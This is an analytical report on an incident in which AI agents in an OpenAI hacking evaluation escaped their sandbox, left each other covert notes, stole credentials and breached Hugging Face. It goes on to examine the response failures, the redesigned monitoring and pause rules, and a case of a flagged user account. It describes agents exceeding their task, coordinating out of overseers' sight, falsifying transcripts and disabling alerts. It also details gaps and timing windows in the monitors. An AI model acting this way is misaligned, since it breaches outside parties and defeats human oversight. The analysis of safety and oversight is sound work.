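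Accounts of early July differ. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reported that OpenAI discovered the agents' messages and shut the channel down. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI cleared the message board and believed it had fixed the problem. Both articles described a talk that OpenAI's researchers gave at a security conference on 5 August. Three weeks later, the technical report said that incident response leaders had not known the board existed.

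These accounts can all be true. The responders of 27 June knew about the board, so engineers may have cleared it deliberately without their leaders' knowledge. They may also have cleared it by accident. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the service on 6 July, which erased every message on the old one. The switch would have cleared the board even if the person making the switch didn't know the board existed.

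It matters which happened, because someone who knew about the board had reason to expect another. Agents that had learned to leave each other notes in one place could do so anywhere else they could write. Agents were online again less than two days after the rebuild, and they had a new board by the afternoon of 8 July.

The alert of 19 July came at 12:03 UTC. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. Meanwhile, agents read 956 stored passwords and other secrets, including some belonging to the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. This activity was separate from the attack on Hugging Face, and at first nobody had a reason to connect the two.

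OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and they contacted the company so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after it was attacked, and had come across the name of an OpenAI server while investigating. OpenAI had approached Hugging Face on 17 July as a supplier with a problem, and on 20 July it at first approached the company as a possible victim that needed a warning. OpenAI concluded that it was probably the source of the attack only when the two companies compared their findings.

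### What a security team asks, and what an alignment team asks

By 5 July, different people at OpenAI had seen agents get online, exchange messages, move through the network and take over a server. Together, these facts suggested that agents in separate runs were sharing ways to get around the test's limits, and would look for a new way whenever someone closed an old one. This was at best distributed knowledge, because no one has shown that any one person knew all of these facts.

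The people who received the alerts were also trying to find out whether an intruder had got in, and the message board was little help with that. If a security team traces suspicious activity to the company's own test, there seems to be no intruder. Some activity that looks like hacking is normal during the test, because the test asks models to hack.

An alignment team, whose job is to get models to behave as their developers intend, would want to know whether the agents were following their instructions. METR reports that the instructions limited each agent to one specified flaw in one target program. Agents went beyond that task when they probed the network and left notes for other agents. The discovery that the activity came from OpenAI's own models was reassuring as an answer to the first question, but it should have caused alarm about whether the models were doing what they had been told.

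OpenAI similarly writes that agents' behaviour can fall outside its usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising such behaviour can take specialists from several teams. If an alert goes to only one of those teams, that team may answer its own question correctly without passing the alert on.

### Was there too little monitoring?

OpenAI had long monitored its models' written reasoning, but mainly when staff used the models for coding, and less during research runs, which include training and tests. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* says that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that OpenAI did not monitor by default. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that the monitoring also failed to alert the researchers running the test. Those researchers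 were best placed to say what the agents should have been doing.

Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) report in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* that two employees emailed top executives months before the incident because they were concerned that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said no new security measures followed.

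Poor monitoring explains the period from 8 to 19 July well. Agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board by 13 July, many of them about cheating on the test or attacking Hugging Face, and OpenAI lists no alert before 19 July. Hugging Face, not OpenAI, locked the agents out. Activity had already dropped sharply early on 12 July, when many agents stopped running at the same moment. METR could not find out why, but suspects an outside process ended their runs.

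OpenAI says that its current monitoring of written reasoning would have caught the activity and paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI is describing an incident it had already studied, as Anthropic was when it made a similar claim about its new blocking monitors. Paging the security team also might not have prevented the break-in, since responders to a security alert on 27 June had found the message board and let the run continue.

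More monitoring would have made less difference before 8 July, because people had already seen the activity in May, June and early July.

### Did people misread what they saw?

The responders on 27 June correctly identified the test, the message board and the movement through the network, but still advised that the run did not have to stop. OpenAI does not give their reasons. The responders may have thought a hacking test was enough to explain a hacking alert, especially if earlier alerts of this kind had turned out to be harmless. Anthropic's monitor made a similar mistake when it treated a real attack as part of an exercise.

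OpenAI's employees may also have had too much to monitor. Calcalistech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*, which carries a Reuters report, cites four people familiar with OpenAI's testing. They said that the company often runs several evaluations at once, and that each produces so much data so quickly that employees find it hard to monitor them all in real time.

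On 5 July nobody doubted that the matter was serious. Responders took the service offline, withdrew the agents' credentials, blocked the routes the agents had used and reported a flaw to the software's developer. These are the right steps after finding a faulty server, but they don't address a model's tendency to look for such servers.

The repairs did not address the cause of that tendency. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. As at Anthropic, agents that could not finish a task looked for other routes, and the unsolved tasks were still in the test when testing resumed on 7 July.

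Misreading therefore explains the decisions of late June and early July better than a lack of monitoring does. It is unclear whether misreading also explains the decisions in May, because OpenAI does not report what the team thought it was looking at then.

### Did anyone have a duty to pass it on?

OpenAI already had a response plan for AI safety incidents. After the attack, it set out to define which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must respond and who may pause or end a run. The old plan was probably unclear on these points.

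Unclear duties are hard to tell apart from misreading, since a responder who thinks a run is harmless has no reason to tell a superior about it. One test is to ask what a clear rule would have changed. A rule to escalate anything serious would probably have changed nothing on 27 June, because the responders did not think the run needed stopping. A rule to tell the alignment team whenever agents in separate runs communicate without permission would have applied in both May and June, whatever anyone thought the messages meant. Leaders could then have had two reports about the message board before they had to deal with the outage.

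Such a rule would require staff to distinguish permitted messages from forbidden ones because, as METR notes, OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents in some settings. It might also produce many reports about trivial notes. Without it, though, each responder would judge the danger before anyone with the relevant expertise had heard of it.

Even a clear duty to escalate would not have been enough. The two employees took their concern to executives who had the authority to act. According to Frenkel and colleagues, the executives understood the request but put the release schedule first. Better information flow would not have reversed that decision, because it was about priorities.

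In October, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported a dispute over the dismissal of staff who had been involved in investigating the attack. Three former employees published a letter answering allegations about their dismissal, and OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement. Whatever the reasons for them, the dismissals could make other employees more hesitant to raise concerns.

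### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the idea of normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets were meant to keep hot gas in. On several earlier flights, the gas had caused damage to the seals that the design did not allow for. Each time, engineers analysed the damage, concluded that the risk was acceptable and cleared the next flight. Every safe return made the damage seem more normal. Vaughan argued that the engineers and managers were largely following their organisation's rules, so the danger could grow without anyone being reckless.

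Some accounts of OpenAI fit this pattern. The Decoder quotes an employee who told *TIME* magazine that models had broken out of sandboxes, the closed environments where OpenAI tests them, and that "we always try to patch them". Several researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May, but they said this after the attack, so it does not show how early they knew. Twice in June and July, staff found agents doing something they should not have been able to do. The tests continued both times, the second time after repairs.

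Shortly before disclosing the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped another internal deployment that had escaped its sandbox, according to The Decoder.

The comparison with the shuttle also fits some people at OpenAI better than others. NASA's engineers knew about the earlier damage and discussed it in formal reviews. By OpenAI's account, its leaders of incident response did not know about the message board, so they could not have come to see it as normal. Another of Vaughan's terms, structural secrecy, describes their position better. It refers to the way an organisation's division of work keeps information from people who need it, even when no one is trying to hide anything. Normalisation may describe the staff who worked closest to the models.

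### How much of this is hindsight?

People who know how events turned out find the warning signs easy to recognize. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in 1975 with an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some readers how the war had ended, then asked how likely each possible ending would have seemed to them if they had not been told. They rated the ending they had been given as more likely than other readers did, even when that ending was false. Psychologists call this hindsight bias.

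OpenAI defends itself by writing that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". This defence has some force. We can't judge the people who responded on 27 June without knowing how many similar alerts they had seen, which OpenAI has not published. If nearly all of those alerts had been false alarms, it was sensible to expect that this one was too.

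But when true alerts are rare, the harm from missing one matters as well as the odds that a given alert is true. The responders did not have to foresee the attack to decide that the run should wait until someone found out why its agents were leaving each other messages.

The defence is strongest for May, when a team had seen an agent's messages and some forbidden internet access but no known damage. It is much weaker for 7 July. By then, responders had evidence that somebody had taken administrator control of an internal server, and they had linked the same service to the agents' messages more than a week earlier. What the agents would do next was already an obvious question.

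The employees wrote their emails before the attack, so the emails avoid the problem in one respect. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, concludes from them that OpenAI should replace its management. But reporters went looking for warnings after the attack, and a warning about something that never happens seldom makes the news. Executives at a large company may receive many warnings. It counts in these employees' favour that they specifically pointed to the monitoring of models during tests, the same gap that OpenAI later set out to close.

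To reduce the effect of hindsight, an outside investigator could strip the responders' notes from 27 June of anything that identifies the incident, mix them with notes on alerts that proved harmless, and ask experienced responders elsewhere which runs they would stop. If most of them would let this run continue, the advice was a normal judgement and the fault lay in the rules, but if most would stop it, the advice was a mistake even by the standards of the time.

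### What the agents told people, and what they falsified

About 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Any of them could in principle have raised the alarm. For METR's investigation, two of its staff and one person from Redwood Research searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that tried to warn a person or considered it. They found three to six that considered it (less than 0.5%) and none that tried.

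Many of the agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few held back from parts of it. Of those that thought about reporting it, some gave up because they reasoned that it was not their job, and others because they saw no way to reach a person, although none of them looked for one. Some took their concerns to the message board instead, and treated the other agents there as an authority. One agent noted that attacking an outside company was beyond the intended scope, but carried on after noting that its task was impossible and its peers were taking part.

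A company could remove one of these obstacles by giving its agents an easy way to alert a person. But an agent that does not treat reporting as its job may not use the channel, so the company would have to test whether agents use it.

The agents also made some of the evidence unreliable. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, METR found that an agent had falsified the record of a command or its result. All the cases it found were small experiments. The agents were trying to fool the test's automated scorer, on the mistaken assumption that it would check how they had reached their answers. METR found very little in the agents' reasoning about deceiving human reviewers.

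A false entry can mislead a reviewer, whoever it was meant for. The agents' preparations were visible earlier in the same transcripts, so a reviewer could have discovered the deception by reading from the beginning, but might have missed it by going straight to a flagged passage.

OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but METR found false entries in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. Both statements could be true if the monitors read a different log from the transcripts METR received. Neither report settles this, and METR had not seen OpenAI's report before the two came out on the same day. Until OpenAI clarifies the matter, an investigator should check important transcript passages against a second record, such as network logs.

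### How far to trust these accounts

METR and Redwood did not set out to establish who at OpenAI knew what. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed to leave out OpenAI's internal investigation and response. They saw only one transcript from before the 6 July rebuild. Their report is therefore strong evidence about the agents in the week of the attack, but it contains almost nothing about earlier decisions by the people in charge.

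The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits. By the end of the first visit, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI later estimated covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. They learned about the falsified entries only on the third visit, after OpenAI had given them a much fuller set of transcripts. If the work had ended after the two days originally planned, their report would have left out one of its most important findings.

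The investigators also relied on AI agents to read most of the material. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR warns that its AI agents made mistakes, tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about, and could have been deceptive without the investigators noticing. The search for agents that considered warning a person may have missed some. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report, though METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, the removals left out nothing important to its conclusions. METR accepted no payment but received free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

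Reuters published the first account of what people at OpenAI had known, *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026), in late July, a month before the technical report. The article relied partly on unnamed people familiar with the investigation and said OpenAI had not noticed the attack until well after Hugging Face had contained it and alerted the FBI. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the story contained "several inaccuracies" but declined to identify them.

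OpenAI's own report later confirmed Reuters' main point by dating the discovery to 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Reuters put the first contact between the companies at around 20 July, but OpenAI had written to Hugging Face as a customer on the 17th. Reuters could not establish why OpenAI staff had searched their logs that weekend; OpenAI attributes the search to the alert of 19 July. Two of Reuters' sources said that OpenAI realised its agents were responsible only after Hugging Face had published its statement. That order is correct, but OpenAI's responders found the stolen credentials by following up their own alert, so they would probably have contacted Hugging Face even without the statement.

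Reuters also reported that an agent had earlier left notes explaining how other agents could escape OpenAI's restrictions, and that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests. Reuters could not link either to the July attack. The notes sound like those on the message board, but OpenAI's report does not mention disconnected monitoring. It is unclear whether the spokeswoman had that claim in mind when she referred to inaccuracies.

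Nearly everything known about the crucial weeks in May and June comes from what OpenAI has chosen to say. By late August, according to Axios, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company, and other states had asked it to preserve its documents. The company therefore has good reason to word its statements about who knew what very carefully. Saying that the message board was "not apparent" to certain leaders does not rule out that someone had mentioned it to them. The on-call notes and messages from 27 June would help settle this, because they should show whom the responders told and whether anyone asked what the agents were writing to each other.

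## OpenAI's alert system after the incident: paging a person within 30 minutes

Four months before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had a monitor that could send a worrying transcript to a person within 30 minutes. It covered the company's internal coding agents, but the attack came from agents in a hacking test. After July, OpenAI extended this kind of monitoring to its research runs and set a rule for what people must do when they receive an alert.

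### The March 2026 monitor

The monitor ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's most capable models at the time. According to Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, the monitor reviewed each session after it ended. It read what the agent saw and did, including its written reasoning, and looked for behaviour that went against the user's intentions or the company's security rules. The more serious cases went to a person within 30 minutes.

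That figure understates the delay because the monitor reviewed sessions only after they ended. If an agent did something harmful in the first minute of a six-hour session, the monitor would not read it until almost six hours later.

OpenAI said in March that the monitor covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, and that most of the rest came from unusual or local set-ups. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that the monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none of the highest severity. That is about seven alerts a day, few enough for a small team to read properly. Some agents tried to get round restrictions or avoid the monitor, and some tried to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI thought they were too eager to finish the user's task, and reported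 no sabotage and no sign that any agent was pursuing its own aims.

These are good figures for a monitor of coding agents, but they gave OpenAI's leaders no information about agents in evaluations, where the monitor was not running. A reader who remembered only "99.9%" could easily have thought the monitor covered evaluations too.

### What OpenAI built after July

OpenAI gave two slightly different accounts of what it had monitored before the attack. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, monitoring mainly covered reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and staff use of the newest models. OpenAI's technical report, published eight days later, describes the focus as internal coding "rather than research workloads". Under both accounts, many runs were unmonitored,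 and in October OpenAI acknowledged that the July hacking tests were among them.

The new system does cheap checks on a lot of activity and expensive checks on the little that looks suspicious. OpenAI outlined it in August and described it in more detail on 29 October. A finding now goes through these steps:

1. Probes examine the model's internal activity at every token, the word or part of a word that a model produces at each step. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI tuned them to miss as little as possible, at the price of more false alarms. It also passes on a random 5% of the activity that the probes do not flag.
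2. A language model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools. Internal coding and the training of the most advanced models skip the probes and start here. In those cases the model checks at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to save space.
3. An investigating agent reads further back, looks up what the test was for, and can run code in isolation to examine the evidence.
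4. For sensitive work, another automated investigation compares the transcript with network records and other data.
5. An alert goes to a person. OpenAI's goal is to send it within 30 minutes of the monitoring system surfacing the activity. If an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour.
6. The people paged have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

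Step 1 includes a random sample because OpenAI is still finding out whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. Like Anthropic's sampling, this sample helps mainly with behaviour that agents repeat, since a single act that the probes miss has only a one in 20 chance of reaching the next step.

Step 4 guards against agents that falsify their own transcripts. Some agents tried this in July, although OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read. An agent that altered those logs would also have to alter the network records to get past this check.

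Step 3 could help or hurt. On 27 June, the people who answered the alert let the run continue after learning that it came from a hacking test. An investigating agent that looks up a test's purpose could treat an alert as harmless for the same reason. It would do better to compare the agents' instructions with what the agents did.

OpenAI also uses separate investigators for security and alignment. The security investigators look for incidents that need someone to step in, while the alignment investigators look for behaviour worth studying. In its August plan, OpenAI listed unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs among the behaviours that may require escalation, so a note that one agent leaves for another could need escalation as well as study.

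By late October, the alert system covered all training runs and evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, and all internal use of Codex. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the system also covered most work with models that OpenAI considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors, though the share varies a lot between runs.

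Both half-hour limits start some time after the agent acts. OpenAI is moving towards checking the most important work at least every 30 minutes. If a check comes 30 minutes after the action, the alert 30 minutes later, and the responders' pause 30 minutes after that, the agent can act for 90 minutes even though everyone met their targets. In July, agents posted Hugging Face's credentials on their message board 26 minutes after they first got data out of its servers. A system this slow has to catch agents earlier, while they are still looking for a way out.

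### Replaying July

OpenAI tested the system by running it on the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident. In this test, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their closed environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, as Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports. In August, OpenAI had said the warning time was more than a day.

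These times are hard to reconcile with the chronology in OpenAI's own technical report. Agents got online just after midnight on 8 July and first extracted data from Hugging Face on 11 July, about 76 hours later. An alert half an hour after they got online would have come three days before the breach. "More than 30 hours" is consistent with a three-day gap but oddly understates it.

OpenAI may have counted from a later escape. In that case, the alert might have come only a little over 30 hours before the breach, when agents had already been online for almost two days and had broken into a customer's system at another company. But the Tribune quotes OpenAI's belief that responders could have stepped in "well before our models were able to access external services", which fits the earlier escape much better.

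Either way, the replay is evidence that the monitors can detect this activity. The July monitors could not have detected it because they were not running. A replay also lets a company compare two versions of a monitor on identical records, which it can't do with live agents.

But OpenAI had already studied the incident when it built the system, so it would learn more from replaying incidents that the people who built the monitors had never seen.

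The replay also doesn't measure false alarms, so a monitor that paged the security team during every hacking test would have passed too. To estimate how often false alarms occur, OpenAI would also have to replay many harmless hacking tests and count the pages.

A replay also cannot show what people would have done, because the records do not include a responder who is woken at night, learns that the agents are taking a hacking test and has half an hour to decide. OpenAI could test this by sending the July alert, as a drill, to staff who do not recognise it.

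The July agents wrote openly about what they were doing, and later models may not. In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi concludes that such monitoring has, or will soon have, little value where it matters most, but thinks that monitors that also cover the agent's actions can still catch some attempts for now. Probes and network records should be more reliable because they do not depend on what the model writes.

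An earlier replay shows how much can depend on how severity is judged. In July, OpenAI tested new safeguards by replaying a small set of cases in which a model had misbehaved during internal use. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model found that something it needed had disappeared, began exploring other machines, and tried unsuccessfully to get into some that belonged to other employees. Probing of other machines also set off the alert of 27 June, and it looks minor in the replayed case mainly because the attempts failed.

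### The September alert

The system's first publicly known test on a live escape was on 20 September. An agent in training had to identify the author of a blog post. It was supposed to have no internet access, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

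This is better evidence than the replay, because nobody could have fitted the monitor to an event that had not happened. In July, agents were online for 11 days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop them.

Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that an automatic shutdown system failed and that the model kept running for two and a half hours after the flag. If the alert was one of the highest priority, the 30-minute rule called for a pause about two hours earlier. So either OpenAI did not class an escape to the internet as a critical violation, or people did not follow the rule, or they tried to and couldn't stop the run. Each of these problems would need a different fix. OpenAI revised its procedures for stepping in.

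According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian report, OpenAI's later searches found other cases in which agents had reached outside services by the same route. The monitor had rated some of these cases as less severe than it should have. Some alerts had also been misread. When an agent failed to get the information it was looking for, this was taken as a sign that it had failed to get out, although its requests had reached outside services.

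The 15-minute delay comes from one event that went well, so it doesn't show how long the delay typically is. There may also have been another escape that weekend. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Transluce, an independent research firm, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not replied to questions about this.

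Kahn concludes that the security changes OpenAI made in August were insufficient. That is clearly right about containment, since the agent got out. The alert worked better, reaching a person in 18 minutes, but OpenAI lacked a reliable way to get the run stopped once that person had been alerted.

### A switch that works in 35 seconds

On 9 November, OpenAI announced a system called Control Room, which gives it such a switch. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Every research job gets an identification number, and when the job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Once someone orders a stop, Control Room refuses all further requests. Output can continue for up to 35 seconds after the order because the software stores permissions briefly instead of checking every time.

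OpenAI put the switch in the software that runs the models because research code changes constantly and differs from team to team. A switch that depended on each team's code would fail wherever a team had left it out or broken it. The switch stops the model, but someone would presumably have to separately stop any program that an agent had already started on another machine.

Jobs that use agents also need an approved safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that the job is safe enough to run. The Insider's Russian report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* adds that the monitor can itself order a stop and OpenAI continually checks for models running outside the system.

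If Control Room breaks down, every request is refused until it works again. Like the green lamp in the brake-fluid example, this makes a fault visible, because a job needs continual permission to go on and a breakdown stops it instead of leaving it unprotected.

### Checking that alerts still arrive

With alert systems, people usually carry on when no page comes, and they can't tell whether the monitors found nothing or the page got lost. OpenAI disclosed in October that its agents had switched off alerts or monitoring during routine coding work, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

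*Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that OpenAI is assessing whether its models have a wider tendency to avoid being monitored. The answer matters a great deal for training but less for the people on call, because they stop receiving alerts through the channel whether an agent disabled it on purpose, an agent misunderstood an instruction, or an engineer made a mistake.

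A company therefore has to check the whole path from the monitor to the person's phone. The simplest method is to plant a harmless test case at an unpredictable time every day and see whether someone's phone rings. If it doesn't, the company learns within about a day that the path is broken.

Planting one case a day tests only the route that case takes. A company can find jobs that no monitor is reading by comparing a list of everything that is running with a list of everything its monitors have read. Control Room already has the first list, at least for research jobs. OpenAI could go further and let a job keep its permission only while a working monitor keeps confirming that it has read the job's activity. If the monitor were switched off, the job would stop too. However, every monitoring fault would also interrupt research.

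Outside testers can find weaknesses that a company's own checks miss. METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. The researchers found several new flaws in the monitoring, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They assessed the system as it stood on 21 July, before most of the expansion. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws affecting its working safeguards, but they had not verified this.

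### What share of findings reaches a decision-maker

Outsiders trying to judge such a system will usually find one impressive figure, such as the share of test attacks that a monitor flags. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that the figures Anthropic and OpenAI publish do not show whether findings reach people. As far as GovAI knew, no other company had published anything about its offline monitoring.

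Both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, transcripts that researchers write or stage to contain the kind of harm a misaligned agent might do. Anthropic reported how often its monitors flagged these transcripts, but not how many of those flagged then passed the later filters and reached a human reviewer. OpenAI reported that its monitor had flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. GovAI objects that this shows little if employees notice only the obvious cases, since a monitor that missed every subtle case could have the same record.

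A single figure can leave out a lot. Suppose, as an invented example, that a company's agents produce 1,000 safety findings in a year.

| Step | Share that gets through | Findings left | Lost at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A monitor examines the activity | 80% | 800 | 200 |
| The monitor flags it | 90% | 720 | 80 |
| The automatic filters keep the flag | 70% | 504 | 216 |
| The reviewer escalates it | 80% | 403 | 101 |

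No step looks terrible, yet only 40% of the findings reach someone who can decide what to do:

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.40

If the company publishes only the 90% figure, readers will think that the system works more than twice as well as it does. The company may also improve the wrong part of the system. A perfect monitor would raise the number of findings that get through from 403 to 448. Improving the filters from 70% to 90% instead would raise it to 518.

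GovAI recommends that companies:

- report what fraction of model outputs they monitor, for each type of deployment
- report what fraction of synthetic attacks the monitoring pipeline sends to human review
- report what fraction of those the reviewers escalate
- report how much time passes between an attack and its detection
- make sure that synthetic attacks resemble the real attacks they stand for

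An outsider needs the first three figures for the multiplication. In the invented company, they would be 80%, 63% (the monitor and the filters together) and 80%.

The other recommendations depend on the last one. Suppose that half of the company's findings are obvious and half are subtle, and that the monitors examine 400 of each. All 400 obvious findings could get through every later step. Of the subtle ones, the monitors might flag 320, the filters keep 104 and the reviewers escalate 3. The combined totals would still match every figure in the table. The company would still report 40%, although almost none of the subtle findings had reached anyone. If its synthetic attacks were all obvious, it would report 80% and see even less reason to worry.

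Since then, both companies have published part of what GovAI asked for. In August, Anthropic gave its sampling rates and reported that its filter discards most true flags in two of the categories it tested. OpenAI has described its coverage by type of model. Its 15-minute delay in September is relevant to the fourth recommendation, but it is a single case. The third figure GovAI asked for would be the most relevant to the events of June, because people saw the alert then and decided that the run could continue.

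Companies have a reason to withhold some of these figures. A model could use the coverage figures for each type of deployment to work out where it was least likely to be monitored. One solution is to show the details to outside evaluators and publish only the totals. After the pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood gave the company a 61-page report and published a broad summary. But CNA reports that OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary and that the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. Readers then still have to trust the company about what they aren't shown, although the figures were supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

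### Pausing by default

On 27 June, responders in effect asked whether there was a good enough reason to stop the run, and decided there was not. The 30-minute rule would have required them to stop it unless they could prove the alert was false. The alert was correct, since agents were moving through the network and leaving each other messages.

Under this rule, responders who are unsure must pause the test rather than wait indefinitely for more evidence. They do not have to weigh a vague danger against a release schedule in the middle of the night, and a junior responder does not have to persuade a manager that the danger is real. On 19 July, more than five hours passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the test, whereas the rule would have called for a pause after half an hour.

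The rule does much less about confident mistakes. Like the Anthropic reviewers who dismissed valid flags, a responder who is sure that a hacking test explains the activity could clear a true alert and believe he had followed the rule. The people who thought agents had failed to get out in September, when the requests had gone through, were also mistaken rather than unsure. And if the monitor rates an alert too low, it pages nobody, so the 30-minute period doesn't start.

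In the August version, a run continued until somebody acted. OpenAI gave the people it paged "the option to end" an experiment and expected them to pause it if they could not clear the alert. It was working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answered the page, and events in September showed why it needed one that worked. The monitor can now order a stop through Control Room, so runs can pause by default unless a person prevents it.

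The main drawback is needless pauses. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company gets 200 of the most serious alerts in a year and that 10 of them are true. Responders clear 152 of the 190 false alerts within half an hour. The other 38 lead to needless pauses, almost four for every justified one. If each needless pause delays a run by six hours, the company loses 228 hours of work in the year, spread over many runs.

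OpenAI's pause after the September escape lasted 11 days, or 264 hours, and stopped the training of all its most advanced models. The company had already halted some reinforcement learning for two weeks from late July, and its largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August. The needless pauses in the example are a small loss by comparison if they prevent even one incident of that size.

Ten times as many false alerts, though, would cause 380 needless pauses, more than one a day. Researchers would complain, and responders would be tempted to call an alert "conclusively" false when they only thought it probably was. The rule would then fail as bedside alarms do. How likely this is depends on the monitors' false-alarm rate, which the replay did not measure. A company could at least watch for this failure by having someone who was not on call re-examine a sample of the alerts that responders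 cleared.

The company in the example could also pause first and investigate afterwards. Each of the 190 false alerts would then stop a run for up to half an hour longer than under the present rule, adding at most 95 hours a year. But the agents behind the 10 true alerts could no longer keep running during the half-hour in which people decide what to do. That seems worthwhile for runs with access to sensitive systems, provided the company can pause a run without ruining it. It is harder to justify for runs that can't reach anything important.

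These measures don't determine when a run can restart. On 7 July, OpenAI restarted its tests after repairing the server, and the agents were back online within a day. The company now plans to specify who may approve a restart. It could hold that person to the same standard as the responders, and keep the run paused until she can show that someone has found and fixed the cause.

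## When a finding must leave the company: the Tumbler Ridge account and the reporting laws

A rule for pausing a run applies to people inside a company, but some findings matter most to people outside it. In June 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user whose conversations about gun violence had alarmed some of its staff, but it did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the local secondary school, and then killed herself.

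### The account that OpenAI banned

This finding was about a user, not an AI system's behaviour, but it began in the usual way. According to the Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026), OpenAI found the account through its efforts to detect abuse, under the heading "furtherance of violent activities". Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that people then reviewed the account to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police.

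The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, adds that the user had described violent scenarios over several days. About a dozen employees discussed them, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police. The managers decided against it.

Accounts differ on how many employees wanted to contact the authorities. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims' families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026) quotes the mother of a badly injured girl as saying that 12 employees had advocated it, but 12 looks more like the number who took part in the discussion. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that the families and other plaintiffs allege in court that two employees who reviewed the account believed the threat was credible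 and recommended contacting the authorities.

In each of these versions, the warning reached people who could act on it. The monitor flagged the right account, and at least some of the reviewers understood what they were reading and passed it upwards, so a better monitor would not have changed what happened in June.

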